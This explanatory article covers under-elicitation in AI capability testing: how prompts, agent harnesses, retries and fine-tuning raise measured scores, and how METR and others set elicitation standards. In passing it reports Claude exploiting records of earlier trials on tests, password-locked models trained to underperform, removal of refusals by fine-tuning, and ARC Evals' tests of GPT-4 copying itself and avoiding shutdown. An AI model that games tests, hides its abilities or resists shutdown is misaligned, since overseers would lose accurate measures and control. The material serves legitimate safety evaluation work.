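# Under-elicitation in AI capability testing and the rise of elicitation standards

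## What elicitation is and why a failed test does not show inability

Elicitation is the work of bringing out an AI model's best performance on a task after its training. Testers may rewrite the prompt, add tools, allow repeated attempts, use more computation or train the model a little further. If they do too little of this, they under-elicit the model, so its score is well below what it could reach with reasonable effort. This matters most in dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as finding software vulnerabilities. If the score is too low, the model looks safer than it is. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly raised the scores of unchanged models, especially in cybersecurity, and evaluators have adopted norms about how hard testers should try.

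*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 100 research-level mathematics questions with known answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search but no means of running code, solved 68 of them. It often used up its text allowance on repeated searches, and it gave no answer to 16 questions. With a code interpreter, which let it run a calculation, look at the result and try something else, it solved 90. The mathematicians also turned the model's effort setting up to its maximum for the second run, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the interpreter, but the model was the same in both runs. Anyone who saw only the first result would have concluded that at least 22 questions were beyond the model when it could in fact solve them. The elicitation gap is this difference between a model's measured score and the score it would get if testers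 put in more effort.

### From task to grade

A common cybersecurity test is the capture-the-flag task. Its author hides a string of text (the flag) in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the solver proves success by recovering it. To give such a task to a model, an evaluator needs an agent harness, also called a scaffold, which is a program that lets the model use tools over many steps. The harness passes on the instructions, runs each command the model writes, returns the output and prompts the model for the next step. The run ends when the model submits an answer or exhausts its token budget, the cap on how much text it may read and write during one run. (A token is a chunk of text, often a few letters long.) A grader then compares any submitted answer with the flag. The full record of the run, including instructions, tool calls and grading, is called the transcript or log.

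So the score reflects the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, and a zero can come from any part of the chain. Anthropic gives the example of its own model Claude Opus 4.5, which first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs to the test, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic does not say how much of the gain came from the harness and how much from the repairs.

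Faults like these also distort summary measures. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Anthropic, METR found that the instructions for several tasks behind this measure were to reach a certain score, but the grader required the agent to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions lost marks. Evaluators call a failure spurious when it has an easy, general fix, as a broken tool or a refusal does, because such a failure is poor evidence about ability.

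### The levers

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs to answer 30 questions about European statistics, three times each, for 90 runs per version of the test. Given the question, the name of the dataset and the output format, the model got 27.8% of the runs exactly right. Adding a card with the dataset's codes and units, but no answers, raised that to 51.1%. In an earlier version, the instructions left out two formatting details that the grader required, and that omission alone lowered the score in one test condition by 23.4 points.

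Asking for a different form of answer can also change the result, but the tester can easily end up testing a different skill. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, began to collapse on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle at seven or eight disks when they had to list every move. A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reported very high accuracy at 15 disks in preliminary tests when the prompt asked for a program that prints the moves. Both results can be correct, because writing a well-known program is a different skill from listing the 255 moves for eight disks without a mistake. Which skill a tester should measure depends on whether the model's users can run the program on a computer, and they nearly always can.

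Tools brought the large gain on the Leipzig questions, but adding tools does not always improve elicitation. When Stump and colleagues gave code execution to the models of spring 2026, the models tried brute-force calculations, ran out of time and did worse than without it, so the mathematicians switched it off. By September, newer models used the same tool well. A set-up that suits one generation of models can therefore hold back the next, and testers have to try more than one set-up.

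The harness determines how a model uses its tools, including what output it sees, how it keeps track of a long job, and whether anything prompts it to check its work. Much of the evidence from cybersecurity concerns the harness. In Google's Project Naptime of 2024, for example, an unchanged model scored far higher on a vulnerability test when it was given a new harness.

Allowing more attempts can also raise a model's score. Necula allowed up to three whenever a program failed to run or printed malformed output, and exact answers rose from 51.1% to 76.7%. The second figure was the same whether the model saw the error message or received only the original request again. The rise was partly due to a safety checker, which had rejected 15 of the 90 programs in the single-attempt version for importing a routine Python module. A new attempt usually passed the check.

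The token budget limits how long a model can work within one attempt. A model that reaches the cap halfway through fails the task, even if it might have succeeded with more tokens. But generous budgets cost money. Stump and colleagues left xAI's Grok 4.7 out of their September tests because they could not bound its usage, which exceeded nine million input tokens in one trial run.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples or rewards, changes the model itself. It can teach a model to use an unfamiliar tool or remove a habit that interferes with the test. In dangerous capability evaluations, the most important such habit is refusal, which testers often avoid by using a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests. To check whether an elicitation method works, researchers can try it on a password-locked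 model, which is trained to perform badly unless its prompt contains a password. Because they know the model has the ability, they can measure how much of it the method recovers without the password. Under certain conditions, fine-tuning can even support a claim about the upper limit of a model's abilities.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it did not succeed with the prompt, tools and budget used in the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore describe a test result as a lower bound on capability. The true level may lie anywhere above it.

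A passed test sets a lower bound on capability only if the success is real. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading records left by earlier trials. Barnett and Thiergart add that success on a controlled task may not carry over to messier conditions outside. A tester can look for these problems in the transcript, but the transcript of a failed run doesn't show what a better harness would have done.

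Results on the Leipzig questions show that a single failure can be weak evidence of inability. In September 2026, four of the 100 questions were not solved by any of the nine newest model configurations, which had one attempt each. Weaker models had already solved two of those four in May, when they had 20 attempts each.

A developer may want to argue that a model is safe to release because it is not capable of serious harm. That argument requires an upper limit on what the model can do, but a low test score provides only a lower limit. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore treats proper elicitation as one of the things that make a finding valid. *Declare and Justify* (2024), an earlier paper by Barnett and Thiergart, lists adequate elicitation among the assumptions that developers should have to state and justify, and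 calls for development to stop if they cannot do so.

Barnett and Thiergart think that testing, at least with current methods, cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities, since there is no principled way to tell whether a tester has got the best out of it. An Alignment Forum essay, *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound. Its position is still close to theirs, because its bound covers what a model will do in a particular deployment, in the hands of particular people, and it describes the effectiveness of elicitation as a messy empirical question. Barnett and Thiergart likewise accept that, where the worry is human misuse, evaluators need only consider what humans can elicit. They see no such limit for a system that acts on its own, which might use abilities that no tester found.

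### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Repetition is the one lever with a simple formula. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 - p, and fails k times in a row with probability (1 - p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 - (1 - p)^k

With p = 0.05 and k = 20, the probability is 1 - 0.95^20, or about 0.64, so a model that fails 95% of single attempts will probably succeed at least once in 20 attempts. For a whole test, evaluators report pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k independent attempts.

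A string of failures is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If its true success rate were 5%, twenty attempts would all fail about 36% of the time. A tester would need 59 failures in a row to rule out a 5% rate at the usual 95% confidence, and that result would apply only to the set-up tested.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is easy to confuse with the chance that all of them do. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test on banking work, a Gemini model solved 19 of 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts but solved no task in all eight. A bank would care whether the model succeeds every time, but one success is enough for an attacker who can recognise it, as anyone can after finding a flag or breaking into a server.

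Real attempts solve fewer tasks than the formula predicts, for more than one reason. The simplest is that tasks differ in difficulty, so putting the average success rate into the formula gives the wrong answer. If half the tasks in a test have p = 0.10 and the other half are impossible, the average is 0.05. The formula then predicts that 64% will be solved after 20 attempts, but the correct figure is 44%. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) sets out the correct procedure, which is to apply the formula to each task and then average the results. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) notes that using the average difficulty instead is optimistic even when the attempts at each task are independent.

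The error can be large. Claude Opus 4.7 gave correct answers in 15% of its runs on the Leipzig questions. From that average, the formula predicts that the model would solve about 96 questions given 20 attempts at each, but it solved 44. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a software engineering test, GPT-6 Astra solved 37.9% of the game tasks on its first attempt. The formula predicts 76% within three attempts, but the model solved 62.1%. It solved 18 tasks in all, ten of them on every attempt.

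Attempts at a single task can also fail for a shared reason. Anthropic notes that if many trials fail because the test machine has too little memory, they amount to one failure counted many times. In its experience, when a leading model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. This makes safety tests hard to interpret, because the strongest evidence that a model can't do a task would also look like 100 straight failures.

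Retries within one run are even less independent, because the model can see its earlier attempts. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models and found that all of them were more likely to repeat a failed command when the command and its error message were in the transcript. Testers therefore benefit more from repetition if they start some new runs instead of only extending a single run.

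### Whose effort the test stands in for

Nobody can try every prompt and harness, so an evaluator has to decide how much effort is enough, which depends on who the test is meant to represent. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* distinguishes malicious actors by their skill at elicitation, whether they know the field well enough to write good prompts and judge the output, and their access to computation. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise recommends separate tests for novices, experts, organisations and states.

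A test meant to represent an ordinary user may be fair if it gives the released product a sensible prompt and a few attempts. Refusals can stay in place, since that user would face them too. A skilled attacker will write a custom harness, run a task hundreds of times and look for ways round the refusals, so a test that does none of this doesn't measure what such an attacker could achieve. For these cases, *When does capability elicitation bound risk* proposes comparing the labour and skill of the attackers with those of the red team, the testers who act as attackers. For example, a red team of a hundred full-time contractors would probably outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and be better at the job.

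Barnett and Thiergart set the same standard, that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, and doubt that evaluations at the time of their paper met it. Evaluators can outperform amateurs, but they may not be able to outperform a state's hackers, whose abilities are classified. Evaluators can partly compensate for having less skill by using helpful-only models and fine-tuning, provided that the attacker has neither.

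That advantage disappears once someone else holds the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Whoever has them can fine-tune away the refusals and run the model in any harness for as long as they can pay for the computation. Tests of a model with published weights therefore have to account for what anyone might ever get it to do, and the Alignment Forum essay concedes that a developer probably cannot build a red team to match the whole machine learning research community. A developer that keeps the weights on secure servers can repeat the tests as methods improve and act on a worse result, but it cannot take back weights it has already published.

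## 2022 to early 2024: prompts and agent harnesses raise the scores of unchanged models

In the spring of 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that adding one sentence to a prompt could sharply raise a model's score on arithmetic word problems. The researchers tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When the prompt simply gave the question and asked for the answer, the model got 17.7% right on MultiArith, a set of problems that take several steps. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step", the model wrote out its reasoning. A second prompt then fed that reasoning back and asked for the final answer, and the score rose to 78.7%. On GSM8K, another set of word problems, the score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%, above the 33% that a fine-tuned GPT-3 had reached. Google's PaLM, a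 model with 540 billion parameters (the trained numbers inside it), improved by similar amounts.

Even these scores were well short of what the models could do. Text-davinci-002 scored 93.0% on MultiArith when given eight solved examples with the reasoning written out, compared with 33.8% when given eight without it. PaLM scored 43.0% on GSM8K with the added sentence, and 70.1% when the testers sampled several lines of reasoning and kept the most common answer.

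The sentence did not help on all twelve tests that Kojima and colleagues used. It made little difference on the two simplest arithmetic sets, which don't require multi-step reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

Some of the apparent gains also came from a bad baseline. In one test, the model reads about a coin that people flip or leave alone four times, and it has to say whether the coin is still heads up. Step-by-step prompting raised the score from 12.8% to 91.4%, but blind guessing would get about half of these right, so 12.8% can hardly measure the model's ability to follow a coin. When the researchers prompted for the answer with the plainer words "The answer is", the baseline was 53.8% and the step-by-step score was 87.8%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the same change of wording removed the gain completely.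 Most likely, the model had been giving answers in a form the grader did not recognise.

A better prompt can raise a model's score and still leave it far behind people. *ConceptARC* is a set of 480 puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new case. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 had reached an accuracy of 0.19 to 0.25, depending on a sampling setting. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported 0.33 with detailed instructions and a solved example, which was still far below human accuracy. The paper concludes that GPT-4 lacks the basic abstract reasoning that the puzzles test. This conclusion goes further than the experiment can support, because it tried only one improved prompt and no other elicitation methods.

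### A common unit for the gains

By late 2023 researchers had published many such techniques, but they had measured them on different tests, so it was hard to tell whether a ten-point gain on a mathematics test was bigger than a ten-point gain on a quiz. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed training computation as a common unit. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training computation to get the same improvement without the technique.

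Showing the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM worked examples with the reasoning written out raised its GSM8K score by more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version would have. Google trained both versions on 780 billion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, training took about 2.9 × 10^23 operations for the smaller version and about 2.5 × 10^24 for the larger, so the technique improved the score by more than a roughly ninefold increase in training computation would have.

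Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques into five classes. The table gives an example of each, with their estimates. The one-time cost is the computation used for any extra training, as a share of that used for the original training.

| Class | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
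| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that explores several courses of action and pursues the most promising | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Choice of solution | A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better training data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

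Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions had a gain of over 3,900 on instruction-following itself, but none on many other language tests. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training computation cost an estimated $50 million, those shares come to $500,000 and $5,000. Many groups that could never train such a model could therefore afford to improve it.

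The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they say they have little confidence in any single figure, though more in the overall picture. Many of the figures are lower bounds, because the published data showed only that an improved small model had beaten a larger one. For step-by-step reasoning, they found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation with data from more recent models. A gain equal to 20 times the training on one test also doesn't make a model as good overall as one with 20 times the training, since extra training tends to help on everything, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. The AI Security Institute has since written that elicitation can be worth "between five and twenty times" the training computation. If it took those numbers from this survey, it has presented two lower bounds as a range and left out the gains below five and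 above twenty.

The unit also can't be used where a bare language model cannot do a task at all, because no amount of extra training would then give the same result. Davidson and colleagues left several agent systems without an estimate for this reason. Evidence about harnesses has to come from running the same model in different ones, as was soon done in a test of software repair.

### GPT-4 on SWE-bench

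*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 real problems from 12 popular Python projects. For each problem, the model receives the project's code and a bug report or feature request, and must edit the code to address it. The edit succeeds if the project's tests pass afterwards.

In the first set-up, the model could not run any code. Each task's codebase averaged 438,000 lines, far more than a model could read at once, so a keyword search selected some files and the model wrote its edit in one go. When the selection was limited to 27,000 tokens, in almost half of the tasks it included none of the files changed by the real fix. The best model at publication, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, and Jimenez and colleagues wrote that the models could resolve only the simplest issues. In results added later, GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31%, and 2.67% of SWE-bench Lite,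 an easier subset of 300 tasks. About 70% of its edits on that subset were too malformed to apply to the code, so they failed before they could be tested. GPT-4 solved only 3.4% of the full set even when the testers gave it the lines to change and a little of the surrounding code, so finding the right file was not the only difficulty.

In *SWE-agent*, several of the same researchers (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) first let GPT-4 Turbo run commands in an ordinary Linux shell and see the results before continuing. It solved 11.0% of the Lite tasks, or 7.3% if the prompt did not include a demonstration. They then designed a harness to compensate for the model's weaknesses. It showed files 100 lines at a time, kept search results short, and rejected any edit that introduced certain errors, such as broken syntax, with a message about what was wrong. With this harness, the model solved 18.0%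 of the Lite tasks and 12.47% of the full set.

Small design choices had large effects. When the harness showed whole files instead of 100 lines at a time, the Lite score fell from 18.0% to 12.7%. A search tool that presented results one at a time, as many human programmers like, scored 12.0%, compared with 15.7% for no special search tool, because the model paged through every result until it used up its budget or context window. Yang and colleagues had capped spending at $4 a task, so 18.0% was not the model's limit even in this harness.

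In June 2024, *CodeR* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reported 28.33% on the same 300 tasks, with one submission for each. Its harness divided the work among several agents that followed a plan drawn up in advance. *CodeR* used the November 2023 version of GPT-4, as Yang and colleagues had, according to the rankings in *UTBoost* (2025). So from one harness to the next, an unchanged model went from 8 solved tasks to 33, then 54, then 85. Lenient grading alone does not explain the gains, because the last two scores fell only slightly, to 17.33% and 26.67%, when *UTBoost* applied stricter tests.

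The model did cost more to run. A solved task cost an average of $0.13 with the keyword search, $1.46 with the plain shell and $1.67 with the purpose-built harness. The first increase came from letting the model act and see the result. The harness's better design then added seven points to the plain shell's score, for another 21 cents per solved task.

The harness also changed which model scored higher. With keyword search, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 3.79% of the full set, nearly three times GPT-4 Turbo's 1.31%. In the purpose-built harness, which its designers had developed with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus solved 10.46% and GPT-4 Turbo 12.47%. The maintainers of SWE-bench now publish a ranking in which every model gets the same minimal harness and a shell. This compares models more fairly, but it doesn't show how high each could score with a harness built for it.

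### Tasks that no harness could fix

Some of the remaining failures came from the benchmark's tasks rather than from the model or its harness. OpenAI wanted to use the benchmark under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, and found that some tasks were hard or impossible to solve as written. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of a task based on a report that a program ignores one of its settings. To pass, a solution had to produce a warning in the exact words that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model never saw.

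OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers on each task. They flagged 38.3% for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct solution. OpenAI removed these and tasks with other serious faults, 68.3% of the sample in total, and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. Its model GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set in the best harness OpenAI tried, compared with 16% on the original.

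GPT-4o must have solved some of the discarded tasks, so not all of them were impossible. If it had solved none, all its successes would have been among the 31.7% of tasks that survived, and its score would have risen to about 50% instead of only doubling. OpenAI concedes that the filter was probably too strict, since an objection from one of three developers was enough to remove a task. The new set also has fewer long tasks than the original, but this does not fully explain the higher scores, because scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, most clearly among the easier ones.

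Neither repair lasted. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records that the organisation later upgraded its harness and that scores improved significantly again. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark it had repaired, partly because the tasks had increasingly entered models' training data, which can make a score too high rather than too low.

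In 2024, though, the concern was that scores were too low. GPT-4's scores ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, and OpenAI took this spread as a reason to allow for improvements that outsiders might make to a model and to repeat its tests even after training ends.

### What ARC Evals said it had not tested

Before any of the SWE-bench results, the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team (ARC Evals, later renamed METR) examined early versions of GPT-4 for signs that the model could copy itself to new machines, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A low score on this test was meant to be reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the harness as a simple loop in which the model could run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person and setting up an open-source language model on a new server.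 ARC Evals found the model ineffective at replicating autonomously.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes the experiments behind this finding as preliminary. ARC Evals could not fine-tune the model, and the report acknowledges that fine-tuning for the tasks might have changed the result. The team also tested only earlier versions of the model. The version OpenAI released could take in longer texts and was better at solving problems, and weaknesses in both areas had held the earlier versions back. The report says that ARC Evals would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning to reach a reliable judgement, but OpenAI released GPT-4 before either was done.

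All of these limits make the result more likely to be too low. The simple harness may also have lowered it. GPT-4 Turbo later gained a lot on SWE-bench from a more elaborate harness, although gains in fixing bugs don't show how much a better harness would have helped with self-replication. METR later wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4, that it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and that there was no formal expectation that its findings would inform the decision to release the model.

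ARC Evals then tested four agent designs on a wider set of tasks. According to Davidson and colleagues, the agents could generally complete the easiest tasks, such as searching a computer's files for a password, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet. The team considered these results specific to the agents it had built, and expected that fine-tuning, better harnesses or custom tools could produce more dangerous agents from the same model.

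Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers account for such improvements with a safety buffer, introducing protective measures at a lower level of capability than the one they consider hazardous. The size of the buffer should depend on how much more a determined user could get out of the model on the dangerous tasks themselves. METR set out to measure this in March 2024.

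## March 2024: METR measures the effect of elicitation and writes guidelines

On 15 March 2024, METR published draft materials for testing whether an AI system could do serious damage while acting on its own. The beta release, version 0.1, included a suite of tasks, an example protocol for a whole evaluation, guidelines on elicitation and a short experimental study. In the protocol, METR (2024) proposed that developers adjust a model's measured score upwards before deciding what precautions it needs. This safety margin allows for later improvements to the model, whether by the developer or by someone who steals the weights. The study was meant to help developers decide how large the margin should be.

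### Six agents built on GPT-4

METR tested three versions of GPT-4: the base model, which OpenAI had trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions; the first released version; and the June 2023 update. All three ran in the same basic harness, which had a short prompt and could run shell commands and Python code. The base model also got a demonstration of how an agent should behave. Any difference between the three scores should therefore come mostly from OpenAI's post-training, which turned the base model into a usable assistant. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it was probably built on a different base model.

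METR then kept the June 2023 model and changed the harness in three stages. It first switched to OpenAI's chat format and built-in method for calling tools. It then added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and looking at images, and made the agent more robust. In the most elaborate harness, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a copy of the same model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of agents' actions, picked the best one.

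The test contained 195 tasks in 12 families. In 137 of them, worth 55% of the score, agents had to research questions or estimate quantities. In others, they had to build small web services, repair broken servers, or keep a process running while a hostile program tried to shut it down. Only two tasks, worth 2%, were about cybersecurity. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents. It allowed 500,000 tokens per task, meant to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would use, and the agents' success rates had levelled off by that point.

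The base model completed 5±2% of the tasks. After OpenAI's post-training, the June 2023 version completed 30±6% in the same basic harness. METR's most elaborate harness raised that to 38±6%, but the gain was not statistically significant. The margins are 95% confidence intervals, which METR calculated by resampling the tasks. If the last two scores were independent, the 8-point gain would have a margin of about 8.5 points, so the real gain could be anywhere from roughly zero to 16 points. The true margin is probably a little narrower because the agents attempted the same tasks.

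METR concluded that evaluators should at least fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before testing it. OpenAI's post-training had improved the score about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best harness. METR also tentatively concluded that once a developer has done this training competently, it did not seem easy to make the agent dramatically more capable, though METR still expected that substantial improvement was possible.

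METR also tried two public harnesses, AutoGPT and an implementation of ReAct, a design in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The same model performed noticeably worse with either of them than with METR's basic harness.

### How far the result can be trusted

The study probably overstated the gains. For some task families, METR had first run a GPT-4 Turbo agent and kept the family only if the agent succeeded at least once. This favoured tasks within reach of GPT-4 agents, where improvements show up most clearly. The team had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% figure may understate what that model could do.

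Other features of the study probably made the gains look too small. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which offered one type of training and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. The team didn't try some obvious techniques, such as training the model that chose the actions on human demonstrations. The tasks also weren't designed to test dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had presumably put less effort into improving those than into ordinary assistant work, so outsiders may have had more room to improve them. Only two of the 195 tasks involved cybersecurity, so the study provides almost no evidence about the elicitation gap in hacking.

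METR's harness gain was small compared with GPT-4's roughly tenfold improvement on SWE-bench. Part of the SWE-bench improvement came from letting the model run commands and see the output, which METR's basic harness already allowed. The two SWE-bench harnesses that followed added seven and ten points, so METR's eight-point gain shouldn't be read as a limit on what harness design can achieve.

METR has since found more evidence that a specialised harness doesn't always help. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compares METR's general-purpose harnesses with commercial ones that developers built for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Anthropic's Claude Code and in a simple ReAct loop, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of bootstrap samples (repeated recalculations on resampled data). GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's own harness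 in only 14.5% of samples. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. These products are mostly for people who check in on the agent as it works, so a test without a user may understate how well they work.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found some much larger differences. It tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a test for general assistants that had supplied a fifth of METR's score in 2024. On the harder of two sets of questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points between harnesses, while GPT-5.5's varied by only 6. The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The harnesses also had different web tools, so their designs may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the results contradicted Starace's prediction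 that stronger models would depend less on the harness. An evaluator can't assume that the eight-point difference METR measured on GPT-4 applies to another model.

### How a gain becomes a safety margin

The example protocol turns a set of success rates into one number, an early form of METR's time horizon. METR sorted its tasks into seven levels by how long they take a skilled human. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and the range is four times longer at each level, up to 256 hours. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds up the seven averages. If the sum is L, the horizon H in hours is

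H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, an agent succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at the five easiest levels and on none above them. L is then 3.34, and the horizon is about 1.7 hours.

Because L is an exponent, a modest improvement in success rates can lengthen the horizon considerably. Suppose a developer has promised extra precautions at a horizon of four hours and measures its model's horizon at three. A better harness then raises the success rate by 8 points on each of four levels. L rises by 0.32, which multiplies the horizon by 4^0.32, or about 1.56. The new horizon is 4.7 hours, so the model has passed the threshold without any retraining, a gain that a margin would have allowed for in advance.

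METR didn't recommend a standard size for the margin, because the right size depends on what the developer plans to do. A company that publishes a model's weights has to allow for any fine-tuning outsiders might do, and one about to train a larger version also has to allow for the effect of the extra computation. METR offered only one general figure, which it called a very conservative bound. If the measured horizon was under one hour, it thought that releasing the model, or scaling it up by as much as four times, was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe.

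METR's founder, Beth Barnes, described another way to build in a margin in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024). An evaluator can make the test easier, for example by giving the agent hints or breaking the task into parts, and check whether the agent still fails. The margin is the difference between succeeding with help and succeeding alone. Barnes also said that before GPT-4's release her team had forecast how quickly the public would find ways to get more out of the model, and that the gains were at the low end of the forecasts. That is some support for a moderate margin, but she said nobody had good evidence of upper bounds.

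METR also wanted a small team to be able to finish an evaluation in about a month, for under $2 million. If a developer's own team can't improve a model's performance much in a month, METR considers that moderately good evidence that nobody else will get huge gains without a large effort. But METR cautioned that the team might have missed an easy trick, and that general progress on agents might later make a difficult improvement easy.

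### Development tasks and test tasks

The elicitation guidelines were meant to help evaluators estimate the capabilities that moderate effort could draw out of a model, without having to do all of that work themselves. METR divided the process into basic elicitation, repeated improvement on one set of tasks, and a final test on a different set.

In the basic stage, the evaluator fine-tunes the model to follow instructions, use tools and work as an agent, and gives it the best harness available. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing, use a command line and see the output, and keep track of tasks too long to fit in its context window. If several versions of the model or harness exist, the evaluator should use whichever scores highest. To check that this work was adequate, METR added that the model should not be noticeably worse than earlier generations at basic skills such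 as following instructions and calling tools in the right format.

The evaluator then runs the agent on a development set of tasks, looks at why it fails and tries to fix the most important causes. The evaluator repeats this until no easily fixed failures remain and every other major type of failure has been dealt with. If new types of failure keep appearing, METR lets the evaluator stop after addressing the top five causes. The agent attempts the held-out test set only after this work is finished, and its score there is the final result.

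Keeping the development and test tasks separate stops evaluators from mistaking their own hints for the model's ability. Barnes told Filan that a prompt that helps on a wide range of tasks is a legitimate part of the agent, because anyone could use it all the time, but a prompt written for one task may contain part of the answer. Ideally, she said, the test tasks should differ from the development tasks by about as much as the real world differs from the test tasks. An evaluator would then see how well the improvements carry over.

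METR had used a looser version of this approach with GPT-4, when it couldn't fine-tune the model. Barnes told Filan that the model was bad at using websites, and that the team expected better software to solve this soon. So a person acted as the browser, describing each page and clicking where the model asked. The team also corrected the model when it referred to text that wasn't there. Without such corrections, every task might have failed for the same temporary reason, and the team would have learned nothing about how the model handled the later steps.

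### Three classes of failure

The most distinctive rule in METR's guidelines is to sort the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them.

| Class | How to recognise it | Examples | What to do on the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists and would work across nearly all tasks | The model refuses on ethical grounds; the harness cuts off part of the instructions; the agent submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left | Fix the problem and rerun, correct the agent and let it continue, or count the run as a success |
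| Real | There is no obvious fix, and the model may not be able to learn the skill easily | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept; it struggles to use information from earlier in the run | Leave it as a failure, after an honest attempt to fix it on the development set |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but might cause trouble on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; the browser can't read one unusual website | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development set and accept any failures that remain |

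Failures caused by bugs in the task, the harness or the computer system are normally spurious. Bad habits in the model are harder to classify. METR suggests that a habit is spurious if an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct it, if GPT-4 could learn to recognise it, and if the mistakes mostly go in the same direction. For example, always assuming that a task is easier than it looks is a spurious fault, whereas sometimes overestimating and sometimes underestimating how many tokens a plan will need is a real one, because no single instruction would correct it.

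METR treats a browser's failure to display one page that the agent needs as a tradeoff, even though it looks like a bug. An evaluator who wrote special code for every such page would be fitting the agent to the test.

The word "real" can also mislead, because METR uses it both for limits of the model itself and for problems that a better harness could solve with a lot of work. A real failure means only that nobody has found a quick, general fix, so the model may still have the ability. The safety margin is supposed to cover what a slower effort might achieve.

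### When a spurious failure should count as a success

The choice of rule can change the score substantially. In an invented example, an agent succeeds in 10 of 40 runs, for a raw score of 25%. Reviewers classify 12 of the 30 failures as spurious and 18 as real. If the evaluator counts the spurious failures as successes, which the guidelines allow, the score rises to 22 out of 40, or 55%.

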